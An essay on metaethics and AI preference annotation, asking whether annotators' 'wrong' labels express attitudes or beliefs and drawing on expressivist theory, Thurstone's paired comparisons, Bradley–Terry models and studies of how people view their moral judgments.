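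The question that comes back is whether a whole community could be mistaken about snooping. This differs slightly from the question that divides cognitivists from expressivists. Realists and quasi-realists say that a community could be mistaken, but some relativists, who are also cognitivists, say that it could not. Ayer would have rejected the question. If we apply Coyne's rule as he words it, a realist and a quasi-realist should recruit the same people.

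Even when a question has a definite answer, that doesn't determine which role annotators should have. There is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, yet Coyne recommends the authority role for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on it, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A developer who is certain that snooping is wrong may likewise think the public should decide what a chatbot tells people about it. Or she may prefer extension, because it keeps responsibility for harm with her company. These are moral judgments about who should decide, and she can't avoid them by handing the choice to a representative panel, because she would first have to judge that a panel should make it.

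## Whether a moral attitude is more than a liking

An annotator might reject a chatbot's reply because it would help someone spy on a partner, or because she can't stand its cheerful tone. Expressivists think both decisions express attitudes. Yet moral disapproval seems to differ from dislike in more than strength. If expressivists can't explain the difference, their theory gives developers little reason to treat moral labels differently from restaurant ratings.

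### Moral disapproval without the word "wrong"

Expressivists explain thinking an act wrong as disapproving of it, so they can't use the natural definition of moral disapproval as disapproving of an act because one thinks it wrong. *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* (Kauppinen, 2009) examines their attempts to find other ways to distinguish moral disapproval. Ayer spoke of ethical feelings, but no particular feeling accompanies every sincere judgment that something is wrong. Later expressivists have therefore tried to identify moral attitudes by what they do.

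Stevenson had already built a demand for agreement into moral language with his "do so as well". Blackburn describes an ascent from plain preferences to preferences we would like other people to share, and then to preferences we demand that they share, so that we are averse to anyone who lacks them. A dislike of olives usually stays at the first stage. Blackburn thinks ethics begins at about the third. The ascent can continue, since someone who opposes cruelty may also disapprove of people who tolerate those who don't mind it. He also suggests that a person's values are the concerns she is concerned to preserve.

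The philosopher Alexander Miller objected that people can have all these attitudes without making a moral judgment. A music lover may dislike Wagner's operas, be glad of it and resist any pressure to change, yet have no moral objection to them. Adding that she must want others to share her attitude doesn't help unless we say which attitude that is. Someone who thinks murder wrong wouldn't be satisfied if everyone else merely found it ugly. She wants them to disapprove of it morally, and moral disapproval is what Blackburn set out to explain.

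Gibbard's appeal to guilt and anger excludes the Wagner case more easily, since few people think enjoying an opera calls for guilt. But Kauppinen doubts that accepting a norm for guilt is enough either. He imagines Bill Clinton deciding after the Lewinsky scandal that he ought to feel guilty, so that he could apologise sincerely to his family, while privately thinking the affair harmless. Gibbard could reply that the guilt would be useful rather than warranted, but he would have to explain "warranted" without relying on wrongness. This reply is harder to make to a case from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in which someone dismisses a foreign housekeeper because his presence makes the children unhappy. Guilt makes sense here even if the employer thinks the dismissal was the right decision overall.

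Kauppinen's own solution is to look at where an attitude comes from. He thinks moral attitudes characteristically result from imagining how any informed and unbiased person would react in the position of the people an act affects. In his example, Paul has helped John move house, but John refuses to return the favour because he would rather watch the television that Paul carried upstairs for him. We disapprove of John although he has done nothing to us, and may do so even if Paul is too good-natured to mind. Kauppinen admits that people also make snap moral judgments and cold ones, which he treats as dependent on judgments formed by sympathy. Many annotators' labels probably express judgments of these kinds, because someone with a long queue of items has little time to imagine anyone's position.

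The Wagner case shows that someone can be attached to her dislike without moralising it. But a developer doesn't need a definition with no counterexamples, and wanting to keep an attitude and demanding that others share it may still be good evidence that the attitude is moral.

### Preferences about preferences

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to describe a person by a single ranking of outcomes. In 1955 John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *subjective preferences*, which reflect his personal interests or anything else that moves him, from his *ethical preferences*, which he forms from an impersonal point of view. To find his ethical preferences, a person should choose between societies as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi pointed out that a man can morally disapprove of an unequal distribution of income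 that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it. He also thought that ethical judgments express only these impersonal attitudes, so his distinction is another answer to the expressivists' question of how a moral attitude differs from a liking.

Amartya Sen thought two rankings were too few. His essay *Rational Fools* (1977), which the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes at length, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her, and she may do so for her neighbourhood or union rather than out of the impersonal concern for everyone that Harsanyi described.

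Sen therefore proposed that we rank whole rankings. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" prefers a ranking with vegetables above lamb to the one she actually has. A moral code can likewise rank sets of priorities as well as identify the best one. It might place the priorities a person acts on below the ideal ones but above pure self-interest, so that she falls short of the ideal but is not as bad as she could be.

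However, not all rankings of rankings are moral. Sen applied the same device to a smoker who wishes he liked smoking less, and this smoker may care only about his health. So wanting a different preference, like wanting to keep one in Blackburn's account, is not enough to make an attitude moral. Sen's work is more useful on evidence. He argued that observing choices is not enough to detect commitment, and that we also need introspection and discussion. For example, two people may both order the vegetarian dish, one because she likes it and the other out of commitment, despite her tastes.

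### Signs that an attitude is moral

These accounts suggest further questions for an annotator who labels reading a partner's messages "wrong". Would she object if a stranger did it, and would she think less of a friend who saw nothing wrong with it? If so, she is making a demand on others. A developer could also ask what it would take for her to accept the practice. Kauppinen thinks a moral demand can rule out other considerations, not just outweigh them, whereas most people who dislike olives would eat one for a few pounds. Finally, the developer could ask whether the practice would still be wrong if she came to approve of it. People who oppose cruelty usually think it would be wrong even if their feelings about it changed, but someone who hates coriander would see nothing wrong with eating it if she came to like the taste.

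None of these tests is decisive. A person with a phobia of spiders may refuse any sum to hold one, and someone who thinks lying wrong may readily lie to save a life. A snob may look down on people with different tastes in wine and dread coming to share those tastes. But an attitude that passes all three tests is less likely to be a mere liking than one that fails them all.

Psychologists have studied similar signs as *moral conviction*, meaning an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. They don't sort topics into moral and non-moral ones because, as the podcast Opinion Science explains, two people might agree about universal healthcare but differ in how far their positions come from their personal moral compass. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this research and concluded that moral convictions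 are psychologically distinct from strong but non-moral attitudes. People with such convictions are more resistant to influence from authorities and peers, and less tolerant of those who disagree. They also tend to regard their convictions as objectively true, which raises the separate question of how people understand their own judgments.

These findings support two of the signs, demands on others and resistance to pressure. They don't help an expressivist define moral attitudes, because the participants relied on their own idea of morality. A developer could likewise ask annotators how far each label reflects their own sense of right and wrong.

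The question might affect the answer, though. In research that Opinion Science describes, merely seeing an opinion as morally relevant made it harder to change. A form headed "moral judgments" could turn some weak likings into firmer views. Reaction times would be a less intrusive measure. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists link low self-awareness to stronger brain reactions to moralized issues* reports a brain-imaging study in which moral conviction sped up people's decisions on political issues beyond the effect of simple preference. Many annotation systems could record how long each answer takes, but careless annotators are also quick, so speed is useful only alongside other evidence.

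### Three questions, one bit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read his partner's messages without her noticing. Reply A gives clear instructions, and reply B declines and suggests talking to her. Annotators could face any of three questions about this pair:

- Which reply do you prefer?
- Which reply is less harmful?
- Which reply would most people accept?

One annotator might choose A for the first question because she finds refusals irritating, B for the second because she opposes snooping, and A for the third because she thinks most people are more relaxed about privacy than she is. Her answers are consistent, because they express a liking, a moral attitude and a prediction about other people. But the dataset records only which reply won, as a single bit per answer. Someone who receives the bits without the questions can't apply Coyne's point that the wording can determine what a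 label reports.

Pooling answers to different questions can produce a score that fits none of them. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, but only 10 of 100 choose A as less harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A scores 0.85 above B on the first question and 2.20 below it on the second. If a developer pools the two sets, A wins 80 of 200 comparisons and scores 0.41 below B. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would score B slightly higher, although the annotators preferred A and thought it much more harmful.

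The difference also affects what a developer can do with the answers. If some annotators like long replies and others like short ones, a chatbot can satisfy everyone by giving each user the length she prefers. But an annotator who opposes helping people spy on their partners wants the chatbot to refuse everyone's requests for such help, not just her own.

### Nineteen crimes in 1927

Researchers collected moral comparisons in pairs long before chatbots existed, and at first they did not treat them as preferences. Thurstone (1927), in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to underline the more serious offence in each pair, and gave them definitions because some students in an earlier trial hadn't known the terms.

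Thurstone supposed that an offence seems somewhat more or less serious from one occasion to the next, varying around an average. If offences k and a have averages m_k and m_a, and the variation in each has standard deviations s_k and s_a, then

P(k judged more serious than a) = Φ((m_k − m_a) / √(s_k² + s_a²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a normal curve in place of a logistic one. Seduction had an average of 2.27 and a standard deviation of 0.44, and forgery had 1.56 and 0.61. The difference of 0.71, divided by 0.75, is about 0.94, so the formula predicts that 83 per cent of students would call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82 per cent. Most predictions were similarly good, though a few were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

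The students placed all four sex offences on the list above every property offence, so they considered seduction more serious than burglary. Thurstone wrote that their judgments might be "quite wrong" by some objective standard, and that he was measuring seriousness only as the students judged it. This leaves open whether the scale measures their beliefs about seriousness or the strength of their disapproval. But he wasn't asking what they liked. A student could underline "arson" rather than "bootlegging" as the more serious offence without preferring either.

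Thurstone identified a weak point in his own argument. His theory describes one person who judges the same pair many times, but he had one answer from each of 266 people. When 75.4 per cent called forgery worse than bootlegging, every student might have wavered but leaned towards calling forgery worse, or three-quarters might have been sure that forgery was worse and the rest equally sure that bootlegging was. Firm disagreement about bootlegging would not have been surprising in Chicago during Prohibition. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons have the same weakness, since a proportion of votes doesn't distinguish wavering individuals from a divided group.

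### Standards instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that today's annotators are also applying standards. Developers typically ask them how well a reply follows its instructions, or how harmful it is. The annotators' answers are *goodness-of-a-kind* judgments, which assess how good something is as an example of its kind, such as a reply to a request, rather than how good it is overall or for the annotator. An annotator's preference for the less harmful reply derives from the standard of harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers who say they are aligning a model with people's preferences misdescribe their method, which uses annotators' choices to teach the model a standard.

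Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate three things that people call preferences. *Welfare preferences* concern only a person's own wellbeing, *all-things-considered preferences* also take account of moral and social considerations, and *elicited preferences* are whatever a training method collects. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Counting those answers equally might promote the users' immediate welfare, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the chatbot should produce the stories, because it ignores the copyright holders. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote on harmfulness will miss the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat elicited preferences as information about what we care about that a developer might reasonably weight unequally.

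This sounds like the belief-report model, but it doesn't require moral realism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people should negotiate the standards for each role an AI system plays, so that a general-purpose assistant would follow an agreed ideal of a good assistant. They think a reward model's single score can be adequate for a narrow task such as travel planning, where people are willing to weigh time against comfort, but they don't expect it to represent what someone values across her whole life.

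Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, suggests that the main problem is the failure to say what preferences are supposed to represent, rather than the use of preferences itself. A nurse may have learned to put a patient's overall care first, and a physician to put accurate diagnosis first. If both compare two replies to a patient, they may choose different ones even though each applies a professional standard correctly. A dataset that records neither the profession nor the standard would make this look like a difference in taste.

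An expressivist can accept most of this, since Gibbard holds that accepting a norm means having an attitude. But someone can apply a standard without accepting it. A detective can admire a burglary as a piece of work, and an annotator can judge that reply A follows the user's request perfectly while opposing what the user wants to do. Her label then reports a belief about how well the reply meets a standard and expresses no moral attitude. Many goodness-of-a-kind judgments may be like this, so anyone who trains a model on them can't assume that the annotators endorsed the result.

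We also can't tell from the question alone which standard annotators applied. Röttger and colleagues gave some annotators only a short definition of hate speech. Those annotators may have applied personal standards, which would still fit the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but their answers couldn't teach a model a shared standard because the annotators didn't have one.

### Answers with no settled attitude behind them

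Thurstone told his students to underline one offence in every pair, even if they had to guess. Some of their choices may therefore have expressed neither a belief nor an attitude. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions were often only weakly related, as if many people had no opinion to report.

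Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a user's request is. Both datasets use a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret, because in four of the seven pairs of requests they examined, one request really was more harmful and should have received a higher score.

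Clearer evidence comes from 44 cases in which a person in PRISM rated exactly the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because the exchange offered nothing to have a stable preference about. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

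These 44 cases were selected from inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that 57 per cent of all ratings are non-attitudes. The figure is also weaker evidence about morality than it appears, because the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were all non-attitudes, while those of exchanges that involved values were mostly constructed preferences. A constructed preference is formed on the spot, but it can still rest on a settled norm, as when a magistrate uses values she already holds to work out a verdict in an unfamiliar kind of case.

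For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of requests that meant the same but were worded differently. The two scores were within 15 points 70.8 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But she might firmly oppose endangering people and not have realised that the second request was dangerous. Her mistake would then be about reactors, and explaining how they work would correct it.

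Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because inconsistencies remained among annotators who had passed attention checks. The researchers also couldn't use people's demographic background, politics or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent.

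The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who gives almost every request a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Removing inconsistent annotators could then favour severe ones whether or not their attitudes are more settled. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

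Critics could say that a better statistical model would solve the problem without a theory of attitudes. Dawid and Skene's method already discounts uninformative annotators, but it uses a single table for each annotator, so it can't represent someone who has firm views about cruelty and none about greetings. More elaborate models can add such differences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should still treat the cases differently, discarding or discounting a non-attitude but rewriting the question if annotators have understood "helpful" in different ways. Repeating items won't reveal those different understandings, because a person can apply her own meaning of "helpful" consistently.

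Repeating a question won't show whether an attitude is moral, either. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to last, survive rewording, predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes, but a lifelong hatred of olives meets all four criteria. A developer who wants to collect moral attitudes could repeat a small share of the items a week later to check whether annotators have a settled view. The developer could then ask those who answer the same way both times whether they would object to someone who disagreed.

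## How people treat their own moral judgments

An annotator who would object to someone with the opposite view may still think neither of them is mistaken. Psychologists have studied this since the early 2000s, mostly by describing a disagreement and asking whether only one side can be right. They call people who say yes *objectivists*, meaning they think a moral claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Moss (2025) points out that researchers have used different terms, such as "realism and antirealism" or "absolutism and relativism", for the same positions, and the same terms for different positions.

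### Must one side be mistaken?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how much they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or "an opinion or attitude". The researchers then picked five statements that each student felt fairly strongly about and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was mistaken.

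Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3 if she called a statement true or false and the other person mistaken, 1 if she called it an opinion and thought nobody had to be mistaken, and 2 if her answers were mixed. Facts averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, 76 people said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement, instead of marking it as true, false or an opinion. Ethical statements then averaged 2.60, not reliably different from the 2.70 for facts.

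These scores are high partly because the chosen statements were ones on which people had strong views. When the 50 students marked all the ethical statements, 62 per cent of their answers were "opinion". Of these students, 61 per cent called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, but only 2 per cent called a statement permitting abortion true. Strength of agreement doesn't fully explain the differences. The students agreed that anonymous donations to charity are good almost as strongly as they agreed that the robbery is bad, but only 36 per cent called the statement about donations true.

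In 17 of the 100 responses to ethical disagreement, a student called her own view an opinion but said the other person was surely mistaken. Goodwin and Darley suspect that these students were inconsistent or confused. A quasi-realist wouldn't, because she too thinks that people with the opposite attitude can be mistaken. In another 11 responses, a student called her view true or false but said that neither side had to be mistaken, which is close to subjectivism. Probably few of the students had a worked-out theory, but neither pair of answers is contradictory.

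Pölzler (2016) re-examined four early studies, including this one, that seemed to show a tendency towards realism. He concluded that the studies show most people are realists about some moral issues but not others.

Children seem to be more objectivist about morality than adults. Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, described disagreements to 84 children aged four to six and 49 adults. Some of the moral disagreements had an obvious answer, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull their hair. Others compared two similar acts, such as spitting at someone and slapping their face. The children said that only one person could be right about the obvious moral questions as often as they did about facts. Adults said so less often about the obvious moral questions than about facts. When the choice was between two kind acts, every adult said every time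 that both people could be right.

However, the close comparisons are weak evidence against objectivism. Whether it is better to help someone with a project or to make them cookies depends on what they need, so a realist could also say that both people might be right about different circumstances.

In a second study, with 137 children and 119 adults, Heiphetz and Young also asked participants which of the two people they liked more. On the close comparisons, adults usually said both could be right but still tended to prefer the one who agreed with them. This looks like a clash of attitudes in which nobody has made an error, though it needn't be specifically moral, since people also tend to like those who share their tastes.

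### Three ratings for every claim

Theriault and Young (2018) argue that forcing people to classify a moral claim as true, false or an opinion may make morals, facts and preferences look more distinct than they are. To avoid forcing a choice, Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, asked 68 adults to rate how far each of 72 claims was about facts, about morals and about preferences, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). The claims were split evenly among the three kinds, but participants were not told which were which.

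| Kind of claim | About facts | About morals | About preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Moral | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preference | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

Only the moral claims scored highly on two scales, the second being preferences. Theriault and colleagues found the same pattern with another set of moral claims, adapted from a standard questionnaire about moral values. They treated both the people and the claims as samples, so their statistics support conclusions about similar moral claims. They also left out controversial issues such as abortion, which Goodwin and Darley's students were most likely to call opinions, so those issues can't explain the low ratings for "about facts".

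The word "about" makes these ratings hard to interpret. A participant might say that "eating meat is wrong" is about preferences because it expresses a preference, because it concerns what people like to eat, or because people disagree over it. Many people also reserve the word "fact" for things that somebody can look up or prove, so they could give a moral claim a low rating for "about facts" and still believe it is true.

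The studies also differed in that Goodwin and Darley presented their students with someone who disagreed with them. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people may describe their moral views as more factual when they have to defend them. If so, an annotator working alone might treat "wrong" as largely a matter of preference, but insist it is a matter of fact when a colleague challenges her label.

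### Moral claims in the brain scanner

In their other study, Theriault and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people while they read the same 72 claims and rated their agreement. The researchers focused on the *theory of mind network*, a set of regions that become more active when people think about what others believe, want or intend. They reasoned that people have to think about someone's state of mind to evaluate a preference but not a fact. If people treat moral claims as subjective, those claims should activate the network too.

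Moral claims and preferences both produced more activity than facts in two regions at the front of the brain. A search of the whole brain found no area where moral claims and facts both produced more activity than preferences. The researchers also compared spatial patterns of activity, and in three of the network's five regions they could tell moral claims from facts more easily than from preferences. They were surprised that moral claims produced more activity than preferences in three of the regions.

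Separate groups of volunteers had rated the claims on several features, including how much each one made them think about mental states. When the analysis controlled for the mental-state ratings, the two frontal regions no longer showed a statistically significant difference between moral claims and facts. Theriault and colleagues conclude that people represent moral claims as largely like preferences, because both make them think about minds.

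But a claim can make people think about minds and still be a factual claim. The researchers located the network in each participant's brain with stories about people who had false beliefs, followed by statements to be judged true or false. Whether a character has a false belief is a question with a correct answer. Someone who reads "it is wrong to read a partner's messages" may imagine how the partner would feel, and a cognitivist would expect her to do so before forming a belief about the act. Theriault and colleagues warn that inferring a mental process from an active brain region has limited explanatory power.

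They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on whether moral claims are objective, which is that a moral claim may tell the reader more about the person who makes it than a preference does. In *Theory of mind network activity is associated with metaethical judgment*, Waytz, Heiphetz and colleagues used an existing dataset to relate the network's activity to features of individual statements. Their results fit the hypothesis that the network processes errors in people's social predictions. If so, a moral claim might produce more activity because it gives the reader more reason to revise her expectations of the speaker.

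Another way to compare moral choices with other kinds is to fit one mathematical model to all of them. In a *drift-diffusion model*, a running total starts midway between two thresholds, at a distance a from each. It drifts towards one of them at an average rate v, with random variation of size s, and the person chooses the option whose threshold the total reaches first. The probability of reaching option A's threshold first is

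P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av / s²))

If the drift v is proportional to the difference between two strengths, u_A − u_B, this is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The drift-diffusion model also predicts how long choices take, so researchers can test it against response times too.

Researchers have used this kind of model for perceptual judgments that have a correct answer, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, and for choices that depend on taste, such as which snack to eat. A good fit to moral choices would be evidence that people reach them by a similar process of accumulation, but it would not show whether they accumulate evidence that an act is wrong or feelings against it.

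### True or false, but not objective

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, argue that many earlier studies conflated the question of whether moral sentences can be true or false with the question of whether anything makes them true independently of what people think. They also point out that when two people from the same culture disagree, a cultural relativist will say that only one of them is right. Researchers who count that answer as realist will overestimate how many people are realists.

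Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 Americans and excluded 55, mainly for inattentive or careless answers. The remaining 117 read about the difference between making a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality, and did exercises to check their understanding. They then answered questions about morality in general and about particular moral statements. In one task they chose the best metaphor for moral facts: discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions.

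About 77 per cent of answers about morality in general were *anti-realist*, meaning that they denied moral truths independent of human opinion, as were 89 per cent of answers about particular statements. Yet participants also classified moral sentences as capable of being true or false 73 per cent of the time when asked in general and 76 per cent when asked about particular statements.

These results are compatible because many participants thought that people's beliefs make moral sentences true. In the general tasks, 36 per cent of answers favoured the view that a culture's dominant moral beliefs make them true, and 25 per cent favoured the view that an individual's own beliefs do. An annotator who holds either view can think she is reporting something true when she labels an act "wrong", without thinking that it is an objective fact.

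A developer who learns that her annotators think morality is subjective should therefore not conclude that their labels are preference data. Their view instead affects the standard for judging a label correct, which may be that of a whole culture or a single annotator. The appropriate standard may also vary between items. On adultery committed out of boredom, the culture was decisive in 43 per cent of answers and the individual in 34 per cent. On early abortion, the figures were 24 and 59 per cent.

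The proportion of anti-realists is less certain than it looks. One task offered six descriptions of morality, four of them anti-realist, so people choosing at random would have given anti-realist answers 67 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 68 per cent. Participants clearly weren't choosing at random, because 30 per cent picked the most popular description and 4 per cent the least popular, but a different set of options could have produced a different total. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance but reply that they discouraged careless answers, partly by making participants explain their choices. In a separate study, their questions about disagreement also gave plausible results for other subjects, with people mostly giving realist answers about science and anti-realist ones about conventions and personal preferences.

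Scoring also makes a large difference. Earlier researchers had counted an answer as realist if the participant thought only one member of the same culture was right. When Pölzler and Wright did the same, the realist share for particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the conflict with the older studies. Pölzler and Wright's participants had also just studied the issue, so the results may not apply to annotators who have never thought about it.

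None of the six descriptions fits a quasi-realist. The description of expressivism adds that there are no facts about right and wrong, which she would reject. She would accept the claim, in the description of realism, that a wrong act would still be wrong if you or most of your culture thought otherwise, so she might well choose that description. The task therefore can't show how many people share Blackburn's view.

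Support for expressivism depended heavily on how the researchers described it. The most popular of the six descriptions was that people who call something right or wrong only express feelings, intentions or attitudes. But when participants had to say in another task what morality most resembles, only 3 per cent chose exclamations such as "Yeah!" or "That sucks!", so few would have supported Ayer's comparison of "Stealing money is wrong" to "Stealing money!!"

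### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

People may be bad at describing how they use moral words, so it is useful to test their use directly. If "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief, then "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as odd as "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong". The second sentence is an example of *Moore's paradox*. It is very strange to assert, but it isn't a contradiction, because murder could be wrong without the speaker thinking so.

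Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked people whether sentences like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" made sense. They compared each one with a sentence about somebody else, such as "Murder is wrong but Ann doesn't disapprove of it", which should sound normal. Participants might reject the first-person sentence only because they were shocked that anyone could fail to disapprove of murder, so the study also used sentences about volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified act, "what she did".

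Denying one's own disapproval sounded odd to participants, who were significantly less willing to accept the disapproval sentences about the speaker than those about Ann. The difference was larger for the sentences about thinking, so denying one's own belief sounded odder.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén suspected that some participants read "wrong" as a report of someone else's moral view. Adding "that's my opinion" after the moral claim made the disapproval sentences significantly less acceptable to participants. Adding "under any circumstance" made no detectable difference, so participants probably weren't accepting the sentences merely because they had exceptions in mind.

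A cognitivist could explain the oddness by saying that people who believe an act is wrong usually disapprove of it, so a speaker who calls it wrong suggests that she does too. But speakers can usually cancel such suggestions without sounding strange. For example, "Marcin ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left some, yet the speaker can naturally add "in fact he ate all of them". The cognitivist therefore needs to explain why the suggestion of disapproval is harder to cancel.

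A larger study by Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner is less favourable to expressivism. Bauer (2026) reproduces their summary in *Talk*, an announcement on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. They tested 1,200 people with a wider range of positive and negative moral terms, and found that participants considered it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. They conclude that moral language does not express approval and disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief. The two teams differ over how odd the disapproval sentences sound, but both found that the parallel with belief is incomplete.

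This is a problem for expressivists who think the parallel is exact. They could reply that the everyday word "disapprove" implies active criticism, which is more than their theory requires. They would then have to name an attitude that sounds as odd for a speaker to deny as her own belief. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén doubt that plans would do better, since "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" seems acceptable to them. Gibbard could answer that the relevant plan is to blame people for murder, including oneself, and neither team tested sentences about blame.

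The experiments suggest that developers can treat a "wrong" label as good but imperfect evidence that the annotator disapproves of the act. Some annotators may be reporting what other people count as wrong. The effect of "that's my opinion" suggests that anyone who wants to collect attitudes could get better data simply by asking whether the act is wrong "in your own opinion".

### What popular opinion can settle

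Some realists argue that ordinary people experience morality as objective, and that this gives us some reason to think it is. Pölzler and Wright think their results undermine the premise. David Brink, a realist they discuss, had already written that he was interested in what moral thought and practice presuppose, not in predicting the result of a Gallup poll. People may presuppose things they would deny in a survey.

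Expressivists can make a similar reply to the finding that most people think moral sentences can be true or false. Quasi-realists expect people to say this, and claim only that moral talk expresses an attitude. Beddor's Ana was mistaken about which things she valued, and people could also be mistaken about whether valuing is a kind of believing. Surveys are therefore weak evidence about what moral judgments are. How people use moral words is somewhat better evidence, because expressivism makes predictions about it.

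Popular opinion is more relevant to interpreting labels, because an annotator answers the question as she understands it. If she takes "wrong" to mean "wrong by the standards of my culture", she will consult those standards, and her label will be evidence about them even if relativism is false. A developer could find out how annotators understand the word by asking them, for a sample of items, whether someone who gave the opposite label would be mistaken and, if so, why.

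The developer should be careful about using the answers to choose a model for each item. Pölzler and Wright's participants saw more consensus on the issues they treated as objective, and felt more strongly about them. A developer who used a belief-report model only for items that annotators consider objective might treat other questions as matters of preference largely because people disagree about them. In a society divided over slavery, whether slavery was wrong could have been one of those questions.

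## When annotators disagree: clashing beliefs or clashing attitudes

In a society divided over slavery, people might have disagreed about what slavery did to the enslaved, about whether to tolerate it, or both. Stevenson built his theory of ethics on this difference. In 1937 he wrote that two people *disagree in belief* when one believes something that the other disbelieves. They *disagree in attitude* (at the time he said "in interest") when one favours a thing, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

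In Stevenson's example, two friends are planning an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony concert. The first can mention that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the second that Toscanini is conducting, each hoping to change what the other wants. A disagreement in attitude can therefore rest on a disagreement in belief, and evidence may then end it. But people can also disagree in attitude when they agree on the relevant facts. In a later example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous and wants to play anyway.

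Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union demands higher wages, it favours something that the company opposes, and the two sides may also disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits. In his view, the clash of attitudes makes the dispute a moral one. It determines which facts are relevant, since a fact that would change nobody's attitude has no bearing on the argument. It also determines when the argument is over, because the two sides can stop once they favour the same thing, even if they still disagree about some facts.

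This last claim is doubtful. The union and the company might both come to favour a pay rise because neither wants a strike, and still disagree about whether the old wages were unfair. Stevenson could answer that their attitudes still clash over something else, such as whether to blame the company for paying so little.

Stevenson's hardest case is an argument between two men about a public dole (payments to the unemployed). One man is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, or one is poor and the other rich. Stevenson thought they could know every consequence of the dole and still disagree. No rational method would then settle the matter, though the sympathetic man might change the cold man's temperament by movingly describing the suffering of the poor. A cognitivist can accept the story but deny the conclusion, since a cold man may be bad at seeing what is owed to the poor, just as a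 tone-deaf man is bad at hearing that a piano is out of tune.

### Is a clash of attitudes a disagreement?

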